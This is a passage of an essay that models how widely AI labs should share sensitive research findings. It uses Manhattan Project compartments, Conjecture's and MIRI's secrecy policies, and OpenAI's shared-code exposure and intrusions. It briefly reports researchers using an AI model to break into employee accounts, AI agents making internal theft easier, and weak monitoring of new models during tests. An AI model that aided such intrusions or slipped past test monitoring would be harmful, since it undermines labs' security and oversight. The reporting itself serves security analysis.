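Finding errors is the easiest contribution to quantify. Suppose the training method has a serious flaw, and each person who checks it independently has a 20% chance of spotting it (an illustrative figure). The chance that at least one of *n* people spots it is 1 − 0.8^*n*, the same formula used for leaks. Four people find the flaw 59% of the time, five find it 67% of the time and ten find it 89% of the time. The fifth person adds eight percentage points, and the eleventh adds only two. In practice,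 people who have long worked together tend to overlook the same things, so an outsider may add more than another member of the same team would.

In *Security Classification of Information*, a guide to secrecy at the US Department of Energy, Quist suggests that errors missed for lack of qualified reviewers may be among the worst results of classification. Secrecy can also exclude people with needed skills, because an advance in one field often depends on an idea from another and nobody can predict who will supply it. Under need-to-know rules, two scientists in the same organisation with the same clearance may be unable to discuss a problem that one of them could solve. Secrecy also leads people to repeat work that others have already finished.

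Recruitment also suffers. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, complained that many scientists avoided its projects because they expected never to be allowed to publish. A Defense Department report made a similar complaint in 1970 about laboratories doing highly classified work. But in the 1950s the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, claimed that the best weapons scientists would leave if nuclear testing stopped. If he was right, some scientists stayed for work that only a secret laboratory could offer.

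Most of this evidence is opinion from scientists and officials, who could rarely compare a secret project with an open one working on the same problem. The Manhattan Project allows one of the few such comparisons.

### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, relied on compartments, parts of the project whose contents were kept from people working on other parts. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes his organisation's two basic rules. People could receive only the classified information their job required. Where possible, they worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. The project also divided up blueprints, and it split orders for raw materials among several suppliers to disguise their purpose.

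The physicist Leo Szilard thought these restrictions had nearly kept the United States from getting the bomb. He set out his complaints in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), which he prepared for the head of the government's wartime research office. From autumn 1940, he wrote, the rules had kept him and Enrico Fermi, who were studying nuclear fission at Columbia University, apart from Harold Urey's group there, which was studying how to separate the isotopes of uranium. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant measurements, but without enough contact with Urey they didn't realise that the separated isotope could make a small, light bomb. A few British physicists who were free to discuss both subjects did realise it, and the British government told the Americans in mid-1941.

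After the war, Szilard told a congressional committee, "We could have had it eighteen months earlier." That is one participant's guess, and his own dates don't fully support it, since less than a year passed between the start of the restrictions and the message from Britain. In his notes, he also blames the project's delays on other things, including a lack of money until the end of 1941. He was sometimes too pessimistic about the project as well. In 1944 he gave the plutonium reactors and one of the two uranium plants little better than even odds of working, and both worked. His account of the missed idea is more persuasive than his estimate of the delay, because the British group saw the answer once its members could combine the two subjects.

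Edward Condon left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, after a month, saying that compartmentalization was like working with "three hands tied behind your back". Other critics objected less strongly. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, asked only that more people in responsible positions be exempt from the compartments. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules for exchanging information between Chicago and Los Alamos might be too strict. Those rules named who could exchange it and required a personal visit for the most sensitive subjects.

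Groves disagreed that compartments slowed the work. He maintained in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that they made the project more efficient by keeping people at their own tasks. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, points out that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of the project's many components. Compartments probably do less harm in building a factory to a finished design than in research, where no one knows beforehand which facts will be useful together.

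Los Alamos was more open internally. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave people access to documents if that would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. He also held a weekly colloquium where scientists discussed technical problems. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Groves complained that the talks covered too much of the wider project, and Oppenheimer replied that they were good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules, even though Los Alamos badly needed that information.

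It isn't clear how much of what Fuchs and Hall passed to the Soviet Union came from their own work at Los Alamos and how much they learned because colleagues there could talk fairly freely. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb in under three years with strict barriers between sites and open discussion inside its main laboratory, so its success doesn't show whether the barriers or the discussion helped more.

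### The weapon of openness

The engineer Kantrowitz (1989) made a broader case against secrecy in *The Weapon of Openness*, a phrase he took from the physicist Niels Bohr. He accepted that openness gives information to adversaries, but argued that in a long peacetime rivalry, an open society gains more from openness than its adversaries do.

Kantrowitz's main reason was that science advances by trying unexpected ideas and eliminating errors. An inventor whose idea meets resistance inside an organisation usually has to win support outside it first, which is very hard if the project is secret. Kantrowitz divided errors into ordinary ones, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, and "cherished" ones, which powerful people want to protect for money, politics or prestige. Critics can attack a cherished error in journals and meetings when the science is open, but in a secret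 project the dispute becomes a political battle that the more powerful side tends to win.

Secrecy also makes it easier to hide waste and wrongdoing. Kantrowitz quoted a 1982 order by President Reagan that forbade officials from classifying information to conceal crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment, and he saw it as a short summary of how people abuse secrecy. He thought these abuses spread slowly, so a new organisation created in an emergency could benefit from secrecy for a while. This is how he explained the success of secret research in the Second World War.

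Kantrowitz's best example was cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, had objected that open research by academics might alert other countries to weaknesses in their codes. Kantrowitz pointed out that Inman was assuming a few mathematicians without access to secrets could find techniques that those countries' secret agencies would miss. If so, they might also find techniques that the NSA had missed.

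Kantrowitz supported his argument with few examples and no measurements, and he admitted that researchers like him start out biased towards openness. But private companies regularly develop successful products in secret. Defence contractors and intelligence agencies have done secret technical work for decades without obviously getting worse, although they might have done better in the open. The NSA also appears to have known about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. The claim that secrecy does a steady amount of harm is therefore easier to defend than the claim that the harm keeps growing.

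The team of four has a good reason to choose a reviewer from outside, because its members may be attached to their own mistakes. If all four have staked their reputations on the method, a fifth person who depends on them for a job may hesitate to say that it doesn't work.

Kantrowitz also proposed a way to get outside help without revealing the secret. For missile defence, he wanted decoy warhead designs to stay secret while separate, open programmes studied the science of telling decoys from real warheads. The team could likewise publish the alignment problem it is trying to solve and compare its method with those outsiders propose. This would add nobody to *n*, but it wouldn't find a mistake in the team's own code.

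### Safety research that stays inside AI companies

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post, argues that unpublished safety work leads to duplication. If AI companies don't share their results, each has to build its own team for every line of research. Independent researchers have to guess what the companies are doing, so they may repeat work that a company has finished, or neglect an obvious problem because they assume a company is already working on it.

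The evidence comes from a few personal accounts and press reports. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some generative AI papers for six months. A researcher at Anthropic said staff were generally free to publish but had to weigh the effort involved. These accounts make it likely that some results stay private, but none includes a count of duplicated projects. The post's author calls parts of it speculative and accepts that much of the work may be unpublished for lack of time.

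Repeating research isn't always a waste, either. A second laboratory that reaches the same result by a different route helps confirm it, as long as the two laboratories learn of each other's work. The post also suggests that a company may apply a safety technique better if it developed the technique itself, and that developing it leaves the company less time to make models more capable.

The post makes exceptions for successful attacks on models already in use and for safety research that would also speed up capabilities. Both are sensitive safety findings, so the case for publishing ordinary safety research doesn't automatically extend to them. The duplication argument still gives the team of four a reason to tell a second laboratory that would otherwise spend a year on the same problem.

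### Putting benefit and harm together

To compare what people contribute with the risk they bring, both have to be in the same units. Let *B*(*n*) be the benefit of having *n* people know the finding, and let *H* be the harm if it leaks. The net value is the benefit minus the expected harm:

V(n) = B(n) − H × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

Here *p* covers the whole period for which the finding has to stay secret. The next person is worth admitting if the benefit they add is greater than their marginal risk multiplied by the harm:

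B(n + 1) − B(n) > H × p(1 − p)^n

For an invented example, let *B* = 100 ln *n* and *H* = 1,000. Each newcomer adds less than the last, because doubling the group always adds about 69 units of benefit. *B* is zero for a single person, so it counts only what colleagues add. The table uses an illustrative *p* of 1%.

| People who know | Benefit | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
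| 5 | 161 | 49 | 112 |
| 11 | 240 | 105 | 135 |
| 30 | 340 | 260 | 80 |
| 50 | 391 | 395 | −4 |
| 100 | 461 | 634 | −173 |
| 356 | 587 | 972 | −385 |
| 10,000 | 921 | 1,000 | −79 |
| 100,000 | 1,151 | 1,000 | 151 |

The best small group has eleven people. The eleventh adds 9.5 units of benefit and 9.0 of expected harm, while a twelfth would add 8.7 units of benefit and the same expected harm. The exact number matters little, since any group of eight to fifteen people comes within five units of the best result.

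If *p* is 0.1% instead, also an illustrative figure, the best small group has 112 people and a net value of 366.

### Why a middling group does worst

At a *p* of 1%, the net value falls as the group grows beyond eleven people, reaches its lowest point at about 356, and then rises. It exceeds the value for eleven people only at around 85,000, which in practice means publication.

A group of 356 has a 97% chance of a leak, so the expected harm is almost as great as if the finding were published, but only 356 people can help with the work. Publishing would let everyone who might contribute do so, and limiting the group to eleven would keep most of the protection against a leak.

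Judging people one at a time is misleading here too. Once the group exceeds 356 people, each newcomer adds more benefit than expected harm, so a team that considered only the next person would admit everyone who applied. A team that already has hundreds of people should compare its total net value with that of publishing, or of keeping the next finding to a short list from the start.

A little algebra shows where the two turning points come from. Write the benefit as *b* ln *n*, with *b* = 100 in the example:

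1. One more person adds a benefit of about b/n.
2. When *p* is small, they add an expected harm of about Hp × exp(−np).
3. The two are equal when np × exp(−np) = b/H.

With *b*/*H* at 0.1, this holds when *np* is about 0.112 or about 3.58. If *p* is 1%, *n* is then about 11 or 358, close to the exact figures. If *p* is 0.1%, *n* is about 112 or 3,580. The left side of the equation can't exceed about 0.37, so if *b*/*H* is larger than that, the two sides are never equal and adding people always helps. In the example, this happens when *H* is below about 272.

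The best small group always has the same *np*, so its total risk of a leak is about the same, between 10% and 11%, whether *p* is 1% or 0.1%. If people are more reliable, the team can be larger, but the risk it should accept stays about the same.

The case for publication assumes that only the first leak does harm, and later leaks add none. That is often reasonable for a finding posted online, but a thief may keep a stolen finding private, and then publication does more harm than the leak did. The example also assumes that the benefit keeps growing without limit, but there may not be 85,000 people in the world who could improve the team's training method.

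Suppose instead, again for illustration, that the only benefit is finding one serious flaw, worth 500 units, and that each person has a 20% chance of spotting it. With the same *H* of 1,000 and *p* of 1%, the best group size is still eleven. Beyond that, the net value falls towards −500 as the group grows, because the benefit can never exceed 500, and publication is the worst choice. Both versions support a short list. To justify publication in the original example, a team would have to show that its readers would add at least 1,135 units, with 1,000 to offset the harm and 135 to match the net value of a group of eleven.

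### When nobody knows p or H

*p* is very uncertain and nobody has measured *H*, so the next table gives the best small group for several combinations of the two. The benefit is still 100 ln *n*, and all values are illustrative.

| Chance that each person leaks | H = 1,000 | H = 10,000 | H = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 112 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1,118 | 101 | 10 |

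If 1% is a yearly figure and the finding has to stay secret for five years, *p* is 4.9%. At an *H* of 1,000, the best group size then falls from eleven people to two.

Underestimating *p* loses more value than overestimating it. If the team admits 112 people because it believes *p* is 0.1% when it is really 1%, the net value is −204, which is 339 units below the best it could have achieved. If the team makes the opposite mistake and admits eleven people when it could have admitted 112, it loses 137 units. If it thinks the two values are equally likely, the best small group has 22 people, which is much closer to eleven than to 112.

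The best size of the group depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm, so the possibility of a catastrophic leak doesn't by itself justify making *H* so large that nobody may be told anything. If the safety research could also help prevent a catastrophe, the benefit grows too, and the answer may hardly change. For the team of four, the relevant comparison is between a competitor getting a cheaper way to train models and a developer relying on an alignment method with a flaw that a fifth person would have found.

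For some findings, extra contributors bring much less benefit to weigh against the harm. A working attack on a model's safeguards, for example, doesn't need dozens of people to improve it. Once enough people know about the attack to reproduce it and fix the model, *B* is nearly flat, and even a reliable newcomer adds more risk than help.

### Choosing people before numbers

The example treats everyone as interchangeable, but people differ in what they can contribute as well as in how likely they are to leak. Suppose eleven people already know the finding and each has a 1% chance of leaking it. An outside specialist would add 30 units of benefit and has a 2% chance of leaking it. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.895, or about 18, so the specialist is worth admitting. A close friend of the team has only a 0.5% chance of leaking it but has the same skills as the people already involved,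 and would add 3 units. The expected harm is about 4.5, so the friend should stay out. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

The Manhattan Project was short of trained scientists, so its leaders decided early on to weigh each person's security risk against what they could contribute, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. In June 1943 an army security officer reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance the next month anyway, describing him as "absolutely essential to the project".

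Szilard would have objected that nobody can tell beforehand who will have the crucial idea, so a project should give the basic facts to a large group. Suppose an idea worth 500 units is certain to occur to one of a hundred outside physicists, each equally likely to have it, so that each adds 5 units on average. Suppose also that a leak does 1,000 units of harm. If eleven people already know and each person has a 1% chance of leaking, telling all hundred adds about 568 units of expected harm, more than the idea is worth. If the chance is 0.1%, telling them adds only about 94 units and is well worth it. His argument is therefore strongest where the people are reliable and the missing idea would be very valuable, as it was for the bomb.

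### What secrecy buys if others find it too

Other laboratories may discover the training method independently, as several teams did with Meltdown. Quist describes how three groups in three countries independently measured roughly how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, all within a few weeks in March and April 1939. Between spring 1939 and the end of 1940, groups formed in France, Germany, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan to study uranium, mostly with weapons in mind. Quist concludes that keeping basic research secret probably only delays others.

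These cases can't provide a general rate of rediscovery, because they are famous examples from a field where many scientists were working on the same problem, and a list of simultaneous discoveries leaves out those that nobody else made. AI companies do resemble the physicists of 1939 in one respect, since several well-funded groups are working on similar systems and all want cheaper training.

In the model, a leak adds less harm when rivals are likely to rediscover the method. If, for illustration, there is a 50% chance that rivals will find it anyway and do the same harm, a leak makes a difference only half the time. This halves the effective *H* from 1,000 to 500, and at a *p* of 1% the best small group grows from 11 people to 26. If the chance of rediscovery is above about 73%, the effective *H* is so low that the group in the original example has no size limit.

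That calculation treats an early leak and a late rediscovery as equally bad, although the team may be keeping quiet to gain the months between them. To account for timing, suppose each person leaks at a rate of 0.01 per year and rivals discover the method at a rate of 0.5 per year, or after two years on average (both rates are illustrative). If *n* people know, the average time until a rival has the method is 1/(0.01*n* + 0.5) years, which is 1.85 years for four people and 1.25 for thirty. Going from four people to thirty therefore shortens the average period of secrecy by about seven months. Without rediscovery, it would shorten it by more than two decades, from 25 years to 3.3.

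Seven months could still matter a lot if the team needs that time to make a fix or to persuade other developers to adopt the alignment method. But secrecy may also slow the team's own work. A 1946 report on American wartime science, quoted by Quist, found that enemy scientists had often discovered closely guarded techniques on their own, and that secrecy had "merely slowed down our own production". If the four researchers take a year longer to finish because they have no help, and their secrecy delays rivals by only seven months, they lose five months relative to those rivals.

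A high chance of theft has a similar effect in the model. If a breach of the team's server is likely to expose the finding anyway, telling one more person appears to do less harm. Securing the server is usually a better response than telling more people.

### Giving each person only part of the secret

The choice of *n* assumes that everyone who is told learns the whole finding. Groves tried to avoid that with compartments, and researchers have modelled the same problem in criminal and terrorist groups. *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) identifies the patterns of contacts that best balance secrecy against the ability to coordinate. When every member is equally likely to be caught, the best pattern is either a star, in which everyone communicates through one central person, or a network in which everyone communicates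 with everyone else, depending on how easily outsiders can detect communication. When members in more important positions are more likely to be caught, the best pattern looks more like a set of cells.

*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) studies who in a criminal organization should hold incriminating information about whom. Members who could expose each other have a reason to cooperate, but if the police catch one, the others are in more danger. The best structure can be a set of isolated pairs, or a hierarchy in which one person holds the information about the others.

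Both models are about identifying members of a group, while a laboratory mostly worries about the content of a finding. A laboratory's staff can also rely on contracts and courts, so they don't need to hold secrets over each other to cooperate. The importance of the person in the middle does carry over to laboratories. Groves was in that position, since he was, according to the Nuclear Museum, the only person who knew about the entire project.

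Suppose twelve people work on a finding, each with an illustrative 1% chance of leaking whatever they know. If all twelve know everything, the chance that the whole finding leaks is 11.4%. If they instead work in three teams of four, and each team knows a different third, the chance that a given team leaks its part is 3.9%, and the chance that all three parts leak is only 0.006%. But someone has to put the parts together. If that is a thirteenth person, who also has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that the whole finding leaks rises to just over 1%, almost all of it from that person.

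The gain from dividing a finding depends on whether each part is harmless without the rest. A long attack procedure may be useless with two-thirds of its steps missing. If each part alone does a third of the damage, dividing the finding among the three teams cuts the expected harm by about two-thirds. If a single sentence from any team reveals the main idea, as it might with the cheaper training method, the risk is still 11.4%, and the team has accepted the drawbacks of compartments without reducing the risk. A reviewer who sees only one part also can't find an error in how the parts fit together, the kind of connection that Szilard and Fermi missed at Columbia.

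## Access rules inside one organisation

If each team decided whom to tell, a company's secrets would be only as safe as its least careful team. A company can instead set rules before anyone has a secret to protect. The policy Conjecture published in July 2022 is useful to study because it specifies who can let a new person in on a secret and who can refuse, and omits only the details of how the company stores its secrets. It is designed to prevent accidental leaks rather than espionage.

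### Three levels and a written list

Conjecture assigns each project one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals | Every project member and the coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as the staff of another alignment organisation | Every project member, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody, since it is already open |

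Every secret project at Conjecture has an access list, which can include people outside the company. The team keeps the list, and anything it has written about the project, in a folder or repository that only people on the list can open. Project leaders check the lists every quarter. Conjecture admits that a list is a minor security hazard, since anyone who obtains it learns who knows what. But without one, members wouldn't know whom they could talk to about the project.

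The private level is much looser. Its list names groups, so nobody can say exactly how many people know. Conjecture called these vague boundaries a necessary evil because it didn't have time to track every conversation, and it told staff to use the level sparingly.

Any employee can ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator must give a good reason to refuse. New work that could conceivably make AI systems more capable is secret by default. This makes it harder to publish something by mistake, but it also creates many secrets, and the policy says a hundred secrets are harder to keep track of than one.

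Conjecture closes off whole projects instead of single ideas partly because an employee who has to remember which of a hundred ideas are secret will eventually slip, whereas "don't discuss this project" is easy to remember. The drawback is that harmless material becomes secret too. If the team of four worked under this policy, its whole alignment project would be secret, even results unrelated to the cost of training. The team could list exceptions, but everyone who knows the secret would have to agree to each one, and even then the information would only become private.

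### Adding a person

Under Conjecture's rules, five people would already know about the training method, because the coordinator has access to every secret. Adding the outside specialist would take four steps:

1. A member of the project discusses the idea with the project leader.
2. The member tells everyone else on the list and gives them a chance to object.
3. If someone objects, the coordinator decides.
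4. If nobody objects, the coordinator can still refuse, but should do so only because of private information about the specialist.

A single objection therefore can't keep the specialist out, although one can stop the project from becoming private or public. The difference makes sense because telling one more person adds far less risk than publication.

However, one commenter on Conjecture's post noticed that a secret's level becomes harder to lower as more people know it, since a larger group is less likely to be unanimous. If each member has the same illustrative 10% chance of wrongly objecting as in the earlier vote, the chance of blocking a beneficial release rises from 41% with five members to 72% with twelve. The commenter preferred a rule under which the number of votes needed would grow more slowly than the group. That would also limit the power of very small groups, which can easily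 agree to a release because they have few members to persuade.

### One person who knows every secret

The coordinator was Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, with three named successors. The company gave two reasons for the role. Employees needed someone who could settle doubtful cases, and whoever ran the company needed to know everything it was working on and what it had deliberately chosen not to work on.

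A coordinator who knows about every project adds little risk to any one of them. Suppose a company has ten secret projects with five researchers each, and each person has a 1% chance of leaking what they know (illustrative figures). Adding the coordinator raises each project's risk of a leak from 4.9% to 5.9%. But there is now also a 1% chance that the coordinator exposes all ten projects, which was practically impossible before.

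The coordinator's broad access is tolerable if the main worry is accidents, since someone is unlikely to let slip ten projects in one conversation. It is much more dangerous if the company faces spies, because an intruder who takes over the coordinator's account can open everything the coordinator can. Conjecture's policy would need to change before it could defend against theft, and the coordinator's access would be a good place to start.

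The coordinator also decides whether a leak was deliberate. Anyone who leaks deliberately is dismissed immediately, including senior leaders. If the coordinator is the suspect, the next person in the line of succession handles the case. Everyone who knows the secret can see how the decision was made. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say they got less explanation than this process provides.

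### Waiting for an answer

The most detailed criticism in the comments came from someone at Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong. The commenter's main worry was that a person who has power over a project but isn't in regular contact with it tends to slow it down. The commenter imagined a team finishing two months late because the coordinator was always busy and the team therefore put off telling three colleagues who would each have sped up the work.

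Some delay is deliberate. In one of Conjecture's example scenarios, an employee at a social event meets someone they may never see again, who has an exciting idea related to a secret project. The employee must still go through the process before discussing the project, and Conjecture says the time this takes "is a feature and not a bug". This pause gives people time to think, but leaving a request unread for two weeks only holds up the work.

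The commenter proposed deadlines for the coordinator:

- the same day, and ideally within three hours, for a question about sharing a private project
- two days for adding someone to a secret project
- five working days for an opinion on changing a project's level, with any change under way within two weeks of the request

Whether one person could meet these deadlines depends on the number of projects. If, for example, twelve secret projects each sent the coordinator one request a week, and each request took two hours to understand and answer, the requests would take up 24 hours a week, which is more than a chief executive can spare. Since Conjecture makes new projects secret by default, the workload would grow with the company.

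The commenter also objected to making decisions by consensus in an organisation that has to move fast, and suggested letting one person decide unless a set number of members vetoed the decision. Outside reviewers were also likely to cause delays. In the commenter's experience, an answer expected in days can take months, so the commenter suggested that the company ask reviewers to promise a reply within a month or so.

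The last suggestion was that two people should know every secret, because a chief executive who alone knows them all has nobody to discuss strategy with. In the ten-project example, adding a second such person would raise the chance of exposing all ten from 1% to 2%. That may be worth the added risk if the second person prevents one bad strategic decision. Teams would also have someone else to ask when the coordinator is away.

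These were predictions about a policy Conjecture had only just published, and the Lightcone commenter asked readers not to take them too strongly. Another reader asked for a report after six months, and joked that Conjecture might have trouble providing one without leaking something.

### What became of the policy

In November 2022, Conjecture published an account of its first eight months. In it, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported that the policy was binding on all employees. They said many people and organisations had praised it, but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and they knew of only one that had done so privately.

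In that account, the company judged that most of its work had made no meaningful progress on alignment, and it decided to publish faster and with less polish, except where the infohazard policy applied. It blamed its slow pace partly on months spent perfecting single projects and making research easy for funders to understand. Leahy and colleagues did not blame the secrecy rules, but they also gave no figures for leaks, refused requests or waiting times, so we can't tell from the account whether the commenters were right about delay.

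### MIRI keeps its research to itself

Four years earlier, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment group in Berkeley, had adopted a simpler and more drastic rule. Most of its results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction its reporters had seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

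Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained the decision in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018). The institute was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim an AI system at a goal, and it couldn't predict what else the answers might be useful for. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that tracks rounding errors, makes computers more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing an insight like that would be safe. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the systems that can. If MIRI's results turned out to be more like probability theory, they might help people build dangerous AI years later.

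Soares also argued that secrecy would make the researchers more productive. Some had been avoiding whole areas of thought because an idea there might prove dangerous to share. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and work out later whether it was safe to publish. A firm boundary around the organisation can therefore make people more willing to talk inside it, a benefit that the earlier calculations left out for groups like the team of four.

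MIRI expected this to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers and to persuade donors. It also expected to get less feedback from outsiders and be less help to other groups. Soares called these drawbacks substantial but expected the research to go faster overall.

The institute had not always let staff talk freely about their work. A researcher who worked there from 2015 to 2017 recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that staff were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone on a secret project to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects. This depends on the executive noticing which projects are related. In the case Szilard complained about, nobody knew that two subjects were related until the same people could discuss both.

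This is one person's recollection of the period before the 2018 announcement, in an essay that criticises the institute in many other ways. Still, it suggests how a rule against outside disclosure can turn into a rule against asking colleagues. Conjecture's policy is slightly more relaxed, since it lets employees tell each other that they work on a secret project, but nothing more.

Two years after the announcement, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the undisclosed project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since MIRI had received more than $6 million that year, even though donors could see little of its research.

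The evidence is too weak to blame the failure on secrecy. Basic research often fails, and MIRI was also pessimistic about most of the alignment research that other groups published. Outsiders might have spotted a flaw in the theory sooner, or had nothing useful to add. Because the work was secret, they couldn't examine it afterwards to find out.

One observation from the same year does support close contact between colleagues. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's research staff moved into shared houses in the countryside. MIRI reported that research seemed to go faster there, with quicker feedback and more changes of direction, including the decision to move away from the failing project. In 2023, MIRI's focus shifted, and policy and public communication were likely to take priority over research.

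### Shared code at OpenAI

Conjecture and MIRI were small organisations that set out to keep secrets. OpenAI is much larger, and its engineers have to use each other's work every day. In November 2026, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express cited five people familiar with OpenAI's practices on how widely information was available inside the company.

OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own job. So *n* for a finding in the shared code included everyone with access to the repository. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting site GitHub and the messaging service Slack.

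OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository doesn't contain all of its code, critical details of its models or the model weights. One of the five people also told Reuters that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

Both accounts can be true. A separate repository protects only work that someone has already recognised as sensitive, and people may recognise this late. The team of four, for example, discovered the savings from its training method while testing it for another purpose. If the code was in a shared repository at the time, everyone with access could have read it before the team realised it needed protecting. This is an argument for Conjecture's practice of starting projects as secret when in doubt, despite the extra work for the coordinator.

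The shared repository also gave intruders more to find. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers, using an Anthropic AI model, broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used them to reach internal systems, including the repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely. Other outside researchers found flaws that let them view employees' internal communications, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). Those researchers said the company at first disregarded their reports.

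Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had this problem. In late October 2026, the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had got into Anthropic's Slack channels, where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records, a description that makes the breach sound much less serious.

### The 2023 intrusion

In 2023, an outsider broke into OpenAI's systems and took details about its model GPT-4. The company told Reuters that the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to all staff. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat* describes the target as an internal forum where employees discussed the technology, and adds that it was separate from other systems and gave the intruder no passwords to them.

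Separation therefore limited the damage, but it couldn't protect anything that employees had posted in the channels. When everyone can read a channel, an intruder may need only one employee's login. If 400 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance of having their login stolen within the year (illustrative figures), the chance that at least one login is stolen is 33%, compared with 1% for a channel with ten members.

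OpenAI's leaders told staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023. Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024) reports that they did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no customer or partner data. They also did not inform the FBI, because they saw no threat to national security and did not believe the intruder had ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, disagreed about the danger. After the intrusion, he shared a memo he had written, called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", with some board members. He later lost his job and said his warnings were the reason, which OpenAI denies.

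### When AI agents can search everything

Large code repositories used to have some protection because they were confusing. Reuters's sources described OpenAI's repository as dense and complicated, which may have deterred some would-be thieves. AI agents can now sift through that much material.

This can raise *p* even if nobody becomes less honest and *n* stays the same. Suppose 2,000 employees can open a repository, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of trying to steal a particular finding from it. If the code is so hard to navigate that only 5% of attempts succeed, the chance of a theft is about 1% a year. If an AI agent raises the success rate to 90%, the chance is 16%. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

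A criminal case from October 2026 involves a search of this kind, although the target wasn't research. US agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. The charges are unproven, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

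An internal search tool that follows each employee's permissions doesn't increase *n*, since it shows people only what they could already open. But it makes careless permissions more dangerous, because a single query can find files that nobody would have stumbled on. A company therefore has good reason to check its permissions before introducing such a tool.

### What tighter access costs

Companies hesitate to restrict access mainly because it slows people down. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to keep a fairly open research culture to attract staff and encourage ideas that might lead to breakthroughs. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that with competition so intense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Some employees who raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders came away thinking that the leaders cared more about keeping pace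 with competitors than about security.

Frenkel and colleagues describe the same pressure in a dispute about monitoring rather than access. Two employees warned that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time.

None of these accounts measures how much time access rules take up. A company could estimate this by counting requests and waiting times, then compare it with the reduction in risk. Suppose the company in the last example moves the finding to a separate repository that only the twenty people who need it can open, and this adds four person-years of work every year. All twenty know where to find it, so the risk of a leak is 0.2% a year. If the shared repository was hard to search, the move was worthwhile only if a leak would do harm equal to at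 least about 500 person-years of work. With AI search, that threshold falls to about 25. These figures are also illustrative, but they show why a company that was right to share its code widely in 2022 might be wrong to do so now.

OpenAI has started to spend more on security. In August 2026, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters's sources. On 3 November, in a post quoted by Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, the company announced another round of security work with Cathedral Systems, the firm that said it had hacked Anthropic. It also raised its rewards for outsiders who report flaws to as much as $172,000 for exceptional findings. Finding and fixing flaws makes break-ins less likely, so it mainly lowers the shared-failure probability,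 *c*, and doesn't reduce the number of employees who can open a project.

### Using a finding without reading it

A company can reduce the number of people who can copy its model weights without reducing the number who use them. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, RAND (2024) points out in a report on protecting weights that most uses of a model don't require full read access to them. Employees can work through an interface that runs the model and is designed to resist copying.

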